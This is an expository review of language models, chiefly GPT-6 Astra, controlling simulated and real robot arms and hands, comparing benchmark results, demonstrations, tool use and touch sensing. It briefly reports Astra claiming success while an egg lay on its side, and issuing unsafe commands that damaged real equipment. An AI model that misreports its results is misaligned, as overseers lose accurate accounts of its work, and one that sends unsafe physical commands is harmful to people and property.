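A language model's slowness matters less when it controls an arm bolted to a table than when it controls a walking robot, so Berman and colleagues let the simulator run during their arm tests. The model still has to find an object in flat camera images, work out where it is in the room and bring a gripper to it at the right angle. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra did this well enough to outrank every learned policy on a large public benchmark, although it failed more than three quarters of its attempts. It is much better at picking up and sorting objects than at fitting them into holes or sockets.

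### From camera image to joint angles

The simulated two-armed robot used by Zhang and colleagues has cameras on its head and both wrists. Seven numbers describe each hand: three for its position in metres, three for its orientation in degrees, and one for the gripper's opening, from 0 (closed) to 1 (open). The model replies with new values for any of these 14 numbers and a short reason, and any number it omits stays the same. In one episode, it picked up a pair of scissors by closing the gripper, raising the hand a few millimetres to check the hold, and then lifting the scissors the required 10 cm.

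Fixed software checks these values, plans and executes the movement, and returns new images along with the remaining error. If the requested hand height is outside the range of 0.7 to 1.565 metres, the software returns an error message and the arm doesn't move. An attempt lasts at most 100 replies, and ends sooner if the arms use up a fixed number of simulation steps. Longer movements use more steps.

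Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Robot Learning with VLM Agents*, describe the path calculation of their own system, GPT-Policy, which drives real arms. It draws a straight line from the hand's present position p₀ to the target p₁,

p(s) = (1 − s)·p₀ + s·p₁

where s runs from 0 to 1, and turns the hand by the shortest rotation along the way. The software takes points along this line and solves the inverse kinematics for each, starting every search from the previous solution. It then assigns a time to each point and slows the motion until no joint exceeds its limits on speed, acceleration and jerk. These steps don't check for obstacles, and Zhang and colleagues note that their planner doesn't guarantee a path without collisions either.

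The model supplies everything that depends on the scene: which object to take, where it is, from which side to approach it, when to close the gripper and whether the grasp has worked. A position is hard to read from a flat image. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *JustRUA*, let Astra write and run short programs during a task, and it used them almost entirely for geometry. In one case it had to find a tube lying on the table. The head camera was 52.6 cm above the table surface, and a pixel on the tube corresponded to a line of sight in the direction

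d = (−0.364, 0.584, −0.817)

measured to the right, forwards and upwards. To descend 0.526 m, the line has to extend by a factor of 0.526 / 0.817, or 0.643. Multiplying the other two numbers by this factor puts the tube 23 cm to the left of the camera and 38 cm in front of it. Astra's next command sent the gripper to within 1.2 mm of the tube's calculated axis.

With this camera, a sideways error of one pixel moves the result by about 2.2 mm. An error of five pixels moves it by about 11 mm, which hardly matters for gripping a large block but is enough to miss a small hole. The method also requires a known height, so for the tip of a tube in mid-air, Astra had to combine the lines of sight from two cameras.

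### GPT-6 Astra against 40 learned policies

RoboDojo, the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues used, consists of 42 simulated tasks for two arms, in five groups. Astra attempted each task 50 times and succeeded in 22.48% of the 2,100 trials. The best of the 40 public robot policies, DM0.5, reached 19.34%. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, succeeded in only 0.88% with the same software, and DeepSeek-Flash in 1.92% of 420 trials. All three models had the path planner, so it can't account for Astra's result.

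| Group of tasks | GPT-6 Astra, success | DM0.5, success |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation to new scenes | 30.50% | 10.95% |
| Precision | 4.00% | 16.75% |
| Long sequences | 8.25% | 19.50% |
| Memory | 38.67% | 47.44% |
| Open-ended instructions | 31.00% | 2.08% |

DM0.5 was ahead in three of the five groups, and Astra's overall lead comes from the other two. The differences are larger on individual tasks. Astra pushed a T-shaped block into place in 60% of trials, while no policy succeeded in more than 0.7%. It completed an equation in 40% of trials, which no policy ever did. But it built a tower in only 2% of trials, compared with 78.7% for the best policy, and never got the tubes into their rack, which DM0.5 did in 59.3%. In one tower trial, it knocked over the existing blocks while reaching for the next one. In a mahjong task, it chose the matching tile but never finished the move, which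 the best policy completed in 90% of trials.

The language models and the robot policies did not have the same information. The language models received a text from the benchmark's wiki that describes each task and the stages that earn partial credit but lists no movements. Zhang and colleagues did not rerun the policies with this text. Robot policies commonly train on a benchmark's demonstrations, while Astra received none in the main test. RoboDojo has no task-specific demonstrations for its open-ended group, which may be one reason the policies did so badly there.

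Another reason is that the instruction has little effect on what many learned policies do. In *ManipScope*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) set up simulated scenes with several objects and replayed each one with a different object named as the target. Ten policies together moved the right object under every version of the instruction in 3.9% of 1,000 scenes. Picking at random would achieve 16%, but the policies did worse because they tended to take the same object whichever one was named. An agent based on GPT-6 followed every instruction in 44 of 50 scenes. The policies had trained on block tasks that never required a choice between objects, so better data might correct this. Two of them did follow instructions about colour. But on any benchmark where the instruction determines which object to take, a language model has an advantage unrelated to how well it moves the arm.

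Zhang and colleagues also tested whether Astra corrects itself when the robot behaves unexpectedly. They took eight scenes in which it had picked up the right object and changed one thing at a time, without explanation. Astra succeeded in all eight with the images upside down and in six with them mirrored. It succeeded in three with a random error averaging 10 cm added to every movement, and in four with the coordinate axes reversed. In one of the reversed trials, the wrist camera showed the near edge of the table after a movement that should have gone forwards, and Astra wrote that it had confused forwards and back. The reversed limits in the description of the move command may have given it a hint. *VICTR* (2026) describes a similar correction without such a hint. When the part Astra was fitting pushed the peg out of place, Astra detected the shift and reached further.

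### Why reported success rates differ so much

Published success rates for Astra on RoboDojo range from about 16% to 82%. The figures come from the two studies above and three others: Zhou, Hou and colleagues' *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026), the Galbot team's *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, and *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*.

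| Source | Set-up | Success |
|---|---|---|
| *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* | No demonstrations | 15.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | All 42 tasks, 2,100 trials, no demonstrations | 22.5% |
| Galbot team | Ten selected tasks, 50 trials | 26% |
| Zhou and colleagues | All 42 tasks, 420 trials, with demonstrations | 26.9% |
| *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* | With demonstrations | 29.7% |
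| Wang and colleagues | All 42 tasks, 111 trials, with depth estimates and code | 43.3% |
| Galbot team | The same ten tasks, with a learned policy added | 48% |
| *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* | With demonstrations and a learned policy | 54.2% |
| *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* | With demonstrations and up to ten times the steps | 81.9% |

The choice of tasks alone can double a success rate. π0.5, a vision-language-action model that several of these studies use for comparison, succeeds in 6.91% of trials on the full benchmark, but its published results average 15.67% on the ten tasks that the Galbot team selected. The two rows with an added policy show hybrid control, in which π0.5 proposes movements and Astra accepts or changes them, so they don't measure what Astra can do alone.

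The largest increase comes from allowing more steps. RoboDojo's standard limits permit between 8 and 76 seconds of arm movement, and Astra uses much of that time missing grasps and correcting them. With up to ten times the allowance, it completed about three quarters of its unfinished attempts, and the gains were largest on precision tasks. The trial continues from whatever state the robot has left, so the 81.9% includes every task that Astra eventually finished, however many tries it needed. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* also shows published results for other methods, but these come from the standard allowance, so only Astra's standard-allowance result can be fairly compared with them.

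More steps don't help if the damage is permanent or if the model doesn't detect what is wrong. In one trial the cup tipped over, and Astra set it upright and went on pouring, but the spilled liquid stayed on the table. In another, the handle of a mug overlapped with its peg in the head camera's image. Astra treated this as proof that the mug was hanging, and the mug ended up on the table.

#### What demonstrations add

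Demonstrations range from clearly harmful to very helpful. Zhang and colleagues gave Astra one successful example of the same task in a different arrangement, and compared 340 trials with trials of the same scenes without the example. Success fell from 22.9% to 17.9% when the example was given as images and hand positions, and to 12.9% when it was given as a written description. They suggest that Astra may have reused positions that were right only in the example's scene, but their experiment could not test this.

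In contrast, Zhou and colleagues found large gains from some kinds of demonstration on five tasks from LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, with 50 trials for each kind. Without a demonstration, Astra succeeded in 64% of trials. Its success rate fell to 46% when it saw only the first and last images of an example, but rose to 78% with written steps and 86% with a combination of images, written steps and recorded movements. When asked to put a mug in a microwave without a demonstration, Astra repeatedly tried to grasp the mug from above, where the open door was in the way. With the recorded movements, it turned the hand and succeeded.

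*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* takes this idea furthest. Before the test, Astra studies a benchmark's training demonstrations and writes itself a package of instructions, reference movements, images, recovery procedures and helper programs. The researchers then freeze the package, and every trial starts with it but with no memory of other trials. They tested this protocol on twelve benchmarks, which include arms, humanoids, dexterous hands, household work and navigation. On four humanoid tasks in which a separate controller handles balance, the package raised success from 70.8% to 90.8%. With the extended allowance, success exceeded 95% on the LIBERO tasks, which closely resemble their demonstrations. The benefit shrinks as the test tasks become less similar to the examples. Without demonstrations, Astra has its largest lead over the policies in RoboDojo's open-ended group,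 but that group became its weakest under this protocol.

Wang and colleagues found that demonstrations did not clearly raise the overall score, perhaps because a better plan can still fail in execution, as happened in the mahjong task. Astra had never tried to pass the tile from one arm to the other before it saw an example. It then copied the handover and set the tile down at the end of the row, but knocked the row over with the final push, and the trial still scored zero. In *VICTR*, too, demonstrations helped Astra less than they helped π0.5.

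#### What the surrounding software adds

Some of the weakness that Zhang and colleagues measured came from their software. It removed all but the last two sets of images from the model's input, so Astra could no longer see an object that an arm had since hidden. The planner also occasionally produced a wild path that swept the arm across the table, and the model received no new images until the arm had finished. Wang and colleagues kept every image and stopped each movement after 0.8 seconds to give the model new ones. On RoboDojo's scale of 0 to 100, which gives credit for partly completed tasks, the score for the precision group rose from 12.7 to 25.0, compared with 24.8 for DM0.5.

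They then added measurements of the gripper's actual opening and contact force, and a map of distances that a separate program estimates from each camera image. The estimates were off by tens of centimetres but put near and far surfaces in the right order. With these additions, the gripper closed on nothing 16 times in 42 trials, compared with 41 times before. Finally, the researchers let Astra run its own code, as in the tube example, and lifted the limit of 100 decisions. Success reached 43.3%, but the effects of the code and the extra decisions can't be separated. A trial now cost at least $12.53, up from $3.76 for the version that only kept all the images. The starting figure of 22.5% comes from the full 2,100 trials and the rest from 111, so differences of a few points mean little.

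The form of the command also matters. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, Astra's success fell from 15.56% to 9.72% when it had to specify joint angles instead of hand positions. This may be because moving a hand straight down requires several joints to turn by different but coordinated amounts, and an error of one degree at the shoulder displaces a hand 60 cm away by about 1 cm. When the model specifies a hand position, inverse kinematics software calculates the joint angles. In the same tests, commands that gave a direction and a distance did slightly better than hand positions, with 18.06% success. Wang and colleagues, however, found that targets relative to the hand's present position lowered the score, and that the arms struck objects 20 times instead of 7. The best format for a hand target is still unclear, but both teams got their best results by commanding the hand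 and leaving the joints to software.

All these attempts are slow. In simulation, a RoboDojo trial took an average of 55 minutes of computing with the standard allowance and more than three hours with the extended one. Even on a LIBERO benchmark where Astra succeeds in over 97% of trials, each trial took nearly an hour and about a million tokens, which would cost about a dollar per kitchen task by the researchers' rule of thumb of one dollar per million tokens. Zhou and colleagues' simpler set-up took 28 minutes per RoboDojo trial, more than ten times as long as a comparison group of learned policies.

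### Other benchmarks and other models

Astra's best direct-control result comes from RoboLab, a simulated benchmark with a single arm. The Galbot team chose ten tasks, mostly picking up a described object and putting it somewhere, and ran each five times. Astra succeeded in 49 of 50 trials and π0.5 in 18. The tasks were of an easier kind than RoboDojo's, and π0.5 was a weaker comparison because it had been trained on the RoboDojo tasks but not on these. *LEASH* (2026) summarises a test by the chip company NVIDIA on RoboLab-120, in which Astra also succeeded far more often than π0.5 but took about 285 times as long for each call. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* also puts Astra ahead of the other methods on RoboLab but calls its success only moderate, so the 98% success rate on the ten chosen tasks should not be taken as representative of the whole benchmark.

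Zhou and colleagues also tested the opposite case, where the instruction is easy and the movement hard. Their LIBERO-GeoMotion tasks require exact alignment, or turning and moving an object at once, and Astra succeeded in 11.1%. On RoboTwin, an established benchmark for two arms, it reached 76%, about nine percentage points more than the next best method. They also sorted 164 tasks from five benchmarks by what each requires. Astra succeeded in 73% of trials that depend on understanding the task and 36% of those that depend on precision. This comparison is rough because the categories overlap and draw on different benchmarks. Some failures fit neither category neatly. In one trial, Astra correctly opened a drawer before going to fetch the bowl that belonged in it, but the open drawer blocked the way.

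Only a few months earlier, language models had completed hardly any such tasks. Berman and colleagues gave each model 200 trials on 40 LIBERO tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove. The models received camera images and readings from the gripper's force sensors. Success rates ranged from 0 to 5.5%, and Claude Mythos Preview had the highest. Newer models got further before failing. Claude Opus 4.6 was much more likely than Opus 4 to reach the right object, touch it and grasp it.

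The most useful aid in those tests was a small red cross on the gripper camera's image, which the model could move to get the identity and distance of the object under it. On a subset of ten tasks, this raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%, whereas full depth maps made little difference. The models apparently had more trouble turning an image into a position than deciding what to do. Astra has improved on this. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, it succeeded in 47.5% of trials on four demanding LIBERO-Plus tasks using ordinary images alone, and in 67.5% with a depth map. Berman and colleagues used different tasks and software, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

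Li and colleagues tested newer models on their *ManipScope* benchmark, which has 48 simulated scenes. Each model attempted every scene five times. The figures are averages across six families of tasks, and the last row shows the best of twelve learned policies on the same scenes.

| Controller | Success | Average time per trial |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.35% | 12 minutes |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 75.65% | 5 minutes |
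| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62.76% | 14 minutes |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 29.48% | 47 minutes |
| G0.5, a learned policy | 42.30% | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra was no more successful than its predecessor but took well under half the time, mainly because it needed 16 calls per trial instead of 25. Claude Opus 5.5 also beat the best policy, so the ability is no longer confined to OpenAI's models, though not all leading models have it, as Gemini 4 Argon's result shows. The comparison with the policies has the weakness described above, because the scenes test whether a robot can follow a changed instruction, which these policies had never been trained to do.

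### Trials on real robots

Zhang and colleagues had planned to run RoboDojo's official hardware tests as well. They stopped because Astra repeatedly issued physically unreasonable or unsafe commands, some of which damaged the equipment, though nobody was hurt. The remaining trials suggested that Astra interpreted the tasks more reliably than it carried them out.

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports a larger set of trials on eight robots, ranging from single arms to a humanoid. Astra had no demonstrations, but people gave it written information such as joint limits, camera positions and, on some robots, where to grip an object. A trial usually lasted up to an hour, and an operator stood by with an emergency stop. Astra picked up and placed rigid objects in 17 of 18 trials. It folded cloth in two of four trials on one arm and failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug, which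 were made on three robots. A true success rate of about 20% could still produce 11 straight failures, but the contrast with picking and placing is far too large to be chance.

Camera views affected whether robots could put a flower in a vase. When a gripper holds the flower by the stem from above, its wrist camera can't see the mouth of the vase below. A one-armed robot dropped the flower beside the vase. On a two-armed robot, Astra pointed the free arm's wrist camera at the vase and then inserted the flower. Human operators rarely demonstrate this use of the free arm because they watch the scene with their own eyes, so a policy trained on their recordings would have little chance to learn it.

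Zhou and colleagues measured 40% success on real robots. Picking and placing was reliable, but some tasks failed every time, and trials lasted up to 20 minutes. *LEASH* also mentions a test by the evaluation group Robocurve in which Astra usually got a block into a bowl but did badly at fitting puzzle pieces.

Information about the particular task can prevent some failures. Cheng and colleagues ran GPT-Policy three times for each task and condition. Astra never picked up a towel or a notebook without help, but it picked up each in two of three trials after watching a video of a person doing it. It never unscrewed a bottle cap without help, but did so in two trials with a video of a robot and in all three when it also had the robot's recorded movements. The video alone didn't help it pull out a plug and put it back. For the plug trials that added the recorded movements, Cheng and colleagues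 list two successes in their table but none in their text, so this result can't count as evidence that Astra can insert a plug.

The robot's own failures can serve the same purpose. In *Learning from Physical Experience* (2026), Astra failed all nine attempts to pick up small objects when it had no memory of earlier attempts. When it could consult its earlier observations, commands and their results, it succeeded in eight of nine. The model and the arm were the same in both cases, so Astra was capable of a precise enough grasp but rarely found one without knowing how earlier attempts had missed.

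Learning by repeated failure does little harm in a simulator, but it may break a real robot or cause it to shut itself off. When the gripper on one arm touched the table while folding thin cloth, it triggered a protective stop, which usually ended the trial. On another arm, two of the three plug-insertion attempts ended with a collision fault in a joint, and Astra could not restart the hardware.

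## Fingers, contact and tools

A gripper with two parallel fingers needs only one number, which sets how far it opens. The robot hands in this section have 16 or 22 finger joints, and when such a hand holds a tool, the robot also has to control the tool's position. GPT-6 Astra does much worse with these hands than with grippers. On 24 tabletop tasks for a humanoid with jointed fingers, Zhou and colleagues measured a success rate of 19% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 37% for the learned policy π0.5 and 60.5% for OpenWAM, another learned policy.

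### The parts of using a tool

Elmoghany, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToolDex*, define tool use by three roles. The hand moves the tool, the tool changes the target, and the hand never acts on the target directly. Driving a screw shows what this involves:

| Part | With a screwdriver | What text and images can supply | What needs touch or practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the tool | Find one that fits the screw | Almost everything, including possible substitutes | Whether a worn tip still grips |
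| Grasping it for its purpose | Hold the handle with the shaft pointing at the screw | Which end to hold, and from which side | Finger positions that stop the handle from twisting |
| Bringing the working end to the object | Put the tip into the slot | The approach, to within about a centimetre | The last few millimetres, often hidden by the hand |
| Controlling force | Press while turning | The fact that pressing is necessary | How hard to press on this screw |
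| Noticing slip | Detect the tip leaving the slot | Large slips, once they have happened | Small slips, while there is still time to react |

A tool also magnifies errors in the grasp. If the tip is 20 cm from the hand, tilting the tool by 3 degrees moves the tip about 1 cm. A sideways force of 5 newtons at the tip twists the handle with a torque of 1 newton-metre, and fingers spread over 8 cm of the handle must resist this with opposing forces of 12.5 newtons. A grasp strong enough to lift a screwdriver can therefore be too weak to use it. In the *VICTR* pilot study, choosing grasps suited to an object's shape was one of Astra's weaknesses, even with grippers.

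### Choosing and designing tools

Language models are good at naming a tool that would work. Elmoghany and colleagues recorded people doing tabletop jobs with ordinary and improvised tools, then showed models the scene and asked which objects could do the job. In 80% of cases, Astra, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 each named the tool the person had used. The scoring was lenient, because a model could list several tools and needed only one match. Several models suggested crushing nuts with a rolling pin, a sensible substitute for a mortar and pestle.

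In *Beyond APIs*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) set a much stricter test with 2,510 generated images of workshops, kitchens and other workplaces. The model has to pick exactly the tools a job requires and put them in the right order. The best of 13 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded in 21% of cases overall, but in 34.5% when the job needed two tools and 0.5% when it needed six or more. Many errors came from choosing a similar tool that was also in the picture.

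A human annotator scored only 38% overall but 75% in familiar fields, so the test partly measures specialist knowledge. Gemini 3.1 Pro also helped check the answer key, which may have favoured it. The test predates GPT-6, as does *PhysToolBench* (2025), in which all 32 models scored well below people. These results do not show how well current models would choose a complete set of tools for an unfamiliar trade.

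Models can also design tools. In *VLMgineer* (2025), a vision-language model designs both an attachment for a robot arm and the movements for using it. The 12 simulated tasks are hard for the arm without a tool, and one is based on how crows use tools to get objects out of narrow spaces.

The models are worse at planning a tool's movement than at choosing the tool. Elmoghany and colleagues asked several of them to draw the path a tool should take across an image. The paths were mostly reasonable for short actions such as pushing and cutting, but less so for sweeping and shaping, which require repeated strokes. For crushing nuts with a mortar and pestle, Gemini Robotics ER, a Google model specialised for robots, drew the approach correctly but left out the repeated grinding.

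### Holding an object and turning it

*Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* tests finger movement separately from holding an object, using simulations in which the hand already has the object in its grasp. The Galbot team compared Astra with policies trained by reinforcement learning, one for each task. On each task, Astra and the trained policy started from the same five saved states.

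| Task | Measure | Learned policy | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a cylinder turning for 20 s | Time steps on target | 76.9% | 0.51% |
| Keep a cuboid turning for 10 s | Time steps on target | 63.5% | 4.4% |
| Move a cylinder to a new position | Successful trials | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Move a cylinder and rotate it by 40 degrees | Successful trials | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

In the two turning tasks, an object is "on target" when it is within 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees, of a target orientation that keeps rotating. Even a motionless object can be on target briefly when the target passes its orientation. The cylinder's target rotates at 1 radian per second and makes just over three turns in 20 seconds. A cylinder that started aligned and never moved would score about 3.5%, more than Astra achieved. The cuboid's target rotates at a fifth of that speed and doesn't complete a turn in 10 seconds.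 A motionless cuboid that started aligned would score about 5%, close to Astra's result.

Astra dropped the cylinder in one of its five runs and used up its allowance of 100 decisions in another. Neither controller dropped the cuboid, but Astra turned it too slowly, missing the target speed of 0.2 radians per second by 0.14 on average.

Holding an object is easier than turning it because the fingers can keep the same joint targets. The PD controllers go on pressing without any new decision, and friction absorbs small disturbances. A finger can only swing so far, so to keep an object turning, the hand has to let go with some fingers and place them somewhere else while the others carry the load.

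Suppose four fingers hold a 200 g cylinder upright in two opposing pairs, each finger pressing with 1.5 newtons. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, they can support 3 newtons, and the cylinder weighs about 2 newtons. If one finger lifts off, the opposite finger must lift off too, or it will push the cylinder sideways. The remaining pair can support only 1.5 newtons, so the cylinder slips unless those two fingers have already increased their force to about 2 newtons each. If one swing of the fingers turns the cylinder by 30 degrees, turning it at 1 radian per second requires one pair to take the full weight from the other about every half second.

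The recordings fit this explanation. Astra hardly changed which parts of the fingers touched the cuboid, while the learned policy kept repositioning them. Astra received the object's exact position and speed, along with contact readings from the fingers, so missing information can't have been the main problem. Each of Astra's commands could last up to a quarter of a second, while the policies issued a new one every twentieth of a second. In the combined task, Astra used up its 120 allowed decisions in 6 to 7.65 seconds, and the learned policy succeeded in four of five cases within the same times.

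The policies also had far more practice. The cylinder policy trained for 524 million time steps, which is about 300 days of continuous turning at 20 steps per second. The cuboid policy had trained on four of the five starting positions. From the fifth, which was new, the policy was on target 69.5% of the time and Astra 2.5%.

### Ten tasks with two hands

The Galbot team also tested whether Astra could pick up and put down objects with a pair of simulated 22-joint hands. The ten tasks included lifting a pot, hanging up a mug and putting bread into a toaster. The team compared Astra with π0.5, which it had trained on 100 demonstrations of each task, and with a hybrid in which Astra supervised π0.5. Scores run from 0 to 100 and include credit for partly finished tasks.

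| Task | Astra alone | π0.5 alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take a toy out of a bin | 22 | 100 | 100 |
| Hang a mug on a rack | 4 | 62 | 82 |
| Put two mahjong tiles in a basket | 18 | 48 | 88 |
| Lift a pot and hold it | 44 | 40 | 62 |
| Stand an egg upright in a holder | 12 | 6 | 38 |
| Put bread into toaster slots | 8 | 10 | 28 |
| Mean of all ten tasks | 16.6 | 44.2 | 61.6 |

Astra often failed at the grasp. Closing all the fingers at once could push the object away, and a weak two-finger grip left it poorly supported. Astra also misjudged results, and in one trial it reported success while the egg was lying on its side.

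In the hybrid condition, Astra's corrections made up 12% of the movement. They mostly dealt with missed or dropped objects and failed placements, for example by steering a wrist towards an object that had moved. The policy supplied nearly all the finger movement. If an object fell into a position that the policy couldn't handle, Astra had to form a new grasp itself and often failed again.

In a disk-stacking test, the right hand had to move a medium-sized disk to a peg before the left hand placed a small disk on top of it. Astra supervised a policy trained for this task and succeeded in five of ten trials, with its corrections accounting for 26% of the steps. In one success, the policy was about to release the small disk too early. Astra delayed the release, lowered the disk until it touched the stack, and let the policy finish. In a failed trial, repeated corrections left the disk tilted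 high on the peg. In another successful trial, Astra twice moved the wrist away from the peg, and the disk reached the peg only after the policy took over again.

The team revised its written guidance between pairs of trials, so the ten results don't measure a single fixed system.

### Putting tools to work

Using a tool adds a second contact, at the far end of the object in the hand. Zhou and colleagues describe Astra failing at this even with simple grippers. When pouring, it tilted the bottle correctly but didn't keep the opening above the cup. When sweeping blocks into a dustpan, it didn't coordinate the broom with the pan and scattered the blocks. On the group of RoboDojo tasks that require rotation, pouring or similar motions, including fastening screws, it succeeded in 11 of 120 trials.

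Showing a robot how people move doesn't solve the problem either. Elmoghany and colleagues compared replaying recorded human movements on a robot hand and arm with two methods that used reinforcement learning to adapt those movements. The last column gives the better of those two methods' results.

| Action and tool | Replayed human movement | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Stir coffee with a spatula | 7.0% | 72.7% |
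| Scoop nuts with a ladle | 22.2% | 66.8% |
| Collect sand with a squeegee | 6.9% | 57.5% |
| Crush a banana with a mallet | 10.2% | 55.8% |
| Crush nuts with a pestle | 7.0% | 46.7% |
| Scoop nuts with a scooper | 31.0% | 45.3% |

Replaying the recorded movements succeeded in 14% of trials on average, and a policy trained only to imitate them succeeded in 4.6%. The two reinforcement-learning methods averaged 40.5% and 55.1%. Practice evidently added something that the recordings lacked, though these success rates are still low for everyday use. Success also depended on the tool. The method with the higher average scooped nuts successfully in 66.8% of trials with a ladle, but in only 31.3% with a scooper.

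*Dex-S0* (Houssaini, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) gives language models a learned controller for the hand. The model names a skill, such as "grasp" or "press", and gives a rough path for the wrist over the next two seconds. Dex-S0 corrects the path and moves the fingers, using the finger angles and a depth camera on the wrist. Given the same word, it wraps the fingers around a spray can but pinches a rubber duck by the head.

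On a real robot hand, Astra had five trials at each task with the Dex-S0 controller and five without it. Astra never managed to spray olive oil or move mozzarella with tongs on its own, but with Dex-S0 it succeeded in at least four of five trials at each. The controller had trained on about 50 demonstrations per skill, with the same objects used in the trials, so it can't yet use just any spray bottle. Astra took around 15 seconds to make each decision.

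A language model without a trained hand controller can sometimes learn a manual task through practice. In simulated versions of the test, Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each had three runs of up to 20 attempts at spraying paint and operating a toaster, with feedback after every attempt. A task counted as learned after three successes in a row. Without Dex-S0, Astra never learned either task, while Claude Opus 5.5 learned to use the toaster and, in one of its three runs, to spray paint. Claude Opus 5.5 needed more than twice as many steps for the toaster as it did with Dex-S0.

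Factories avoid most of these difficulties by removing the uncertainty, so their scripts need little decision logic. An engineer can bolt a screwdriver to the arm, so the robot never has to choose or grasp it. A fixture clamps the part in a known position, and the screwdriver's motor can stop at a set torque.

Houssaini and colleagues measured how much such a script depends on exact positions. Their scripted controller knew where everything was in the simulation and completed every trial of all four tasks. They then shifted its commands by a fixed distance as the hand approached an object:

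| Error in position | Spray can, script alone | Toaster, script alone | Spray can, with Dex-S0 | Toaster, with Dex-S0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| 2 cm | 46% | 30% | 100% | 90% |
| 3 cm | 32% | 2% | 98% | 88% |
| 5 cm | 18% | 0% | 98% | 80% |

With perfect information, the script was slightly better at operating the toaster than the learned controller, but an error of 3 cm completely reversed this result. Factories keep the error small by using fixtures, which engineers have to build and adjust for each new part. A kitchen has no fixtures to hold the bread in place.

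### Brooks's argument about touch

*Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, by the roboticist Brooks (2025), argues that companies are training humanoids on the wrong data. It names Figure and Tesla, which planned to teach robots manual skills from videos of people's hands. Software for speech, images and text learned from large amounts of data, but engineers had first put that data into a suitable form. The telephone industry, for example, had worked out which parts of a sound a listener needs to understand speech. Engineers have no comparable tradition of recording, storing and replaying touch.

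Brooks illustrates how much hands depend on touch with a filmed experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. A woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles and takes about four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, and some of them respond to the faint vibrations of an object starting to slip. Brooks thinks robots need to learn a plan that touch can adjust, whereas most current policies map each sensor reading directly to a movement. He expects the profitable deployment of humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. Brooks has a commercial interest in the question, since his company sells wheeled warehouse robots.

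Later experiments support him on the value of touch. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-6-Astra Understands Touch and Outperform Vision-Tactile-Language-Action Models*, gave Astra readings from soft simulated fingertips that record how deeply and in which direction an object deforms them. Astra also had guidance it had written from expert demonstrations. It inserted a tube into a hole in 31 of 100 trials without touch and 99 of 100 with it. In one trial it pushed straight down and then to the left, backing off both times when the fingertips deformed strongly. It then pushed to the right, met less resistance and continued in that direction.

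Across five contact tasks, Astra with touch averaged a 93.8% success rate, close to the 96.2% of the best learned policy with touch. π0.5, which had only cameras, averaged 43%. But it lifted a bottle in all 100 trials, so the need for touch depends on the task.

Zhou and colleagues found a smaller benefit on five tasks from the same benchmark. Astra succeeded in 14% of trials with camera images alone, 30% with added images from the touch sensors, and 50% when it received the measured forces as text instead. The touch images and the force readings came from the same sensors, which fits Brooks's point that the form of the data matters.

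The *ToolDex* results support his objection to learning from human motion alone, since replay and imitation mostly failed. They also suggest a remedy he gives less weight, letting the robot practise after it has seen the motion. Figure has since added the fingertip sensors described earlier.

Other results suggest that some dexterous skills don't require touch. Dex-S0 handled tongs and a spray bottle on a real robot without touch sensors. Its depth camera let it correct the hand before contact, and without that camera Astra's average success in simulation fell from 93% to 13%. But Dex-S0 learned from people operating the robot hand remotely, not from videos of human hands, and its tasks used familiar objects. The policy that kept the cylinder turning in Galbot's test didn't receive touch readings either. The simulator gave it the cylinder's exact position, which a real robot would have to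 estimate while its own fingers block the view.

Adding touch sensors doesn't give a model the skill to use them. Astra received 48 force values from the fingers at every decision when it had to slide a cylinder to a new position within the hand. It never dropped the cylinder, but it missed the target in four of five trials.

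## Language models as authors of robot software

A language model that needs seconds for every command is too slow to balance a robot, but it can write a program that does. Carvalho and Nolfi's pole-balancing programs worked this way. A PD controller running at 500 Hz issues 30,000 commands a minute, while a model that commands the motors itself at 0.4 Hz issues 24. However, the model has to anticipate what will happen, because the finished program responds only to events its code covers.

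A short program can produce a complicated movement by calling functions that already implement it. A program's value as evidence of its author's understanding of movement therefore depends on what those functions do.

### Code as Policies

Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Code as Policies*, gave Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, a list of robot functions and a few instructions with matching programs. Codex then wrote programs for new instructions. One instruction was to keep moving a red block 5 cm to the right for as long as it was to the left of a blue bowl. The result was essentially this:

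```
while get_pos('red block')[0] < get_pos('blue bowl')[0]:
    new_place = get_pos('red block') + [0.05, 0]
    put_first_on_second('red block', new_place)
```

If the block starts 12 cm to the left of the bowl, the loop runs three times and leaves the block 3 cm to the right. None of the examples that Codex received contained such a loop, but the program it generated correctly measures the position again after each move.

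The two functions handle nearly all the sensing and movement. `get_pos` runs an object detector on the camera image and returns the position of whatever the words describe. `put_first_on_second` picks up the block and puts it in the new place. On the real arm, this was a hand-written routine for a suction gripper, which has no fingers to position. Codex contributed the comparison, the distance and the order of the steps. It could also turn vague words into numbers. For example, when asked to repeat a movement faster, it doubled the speed.

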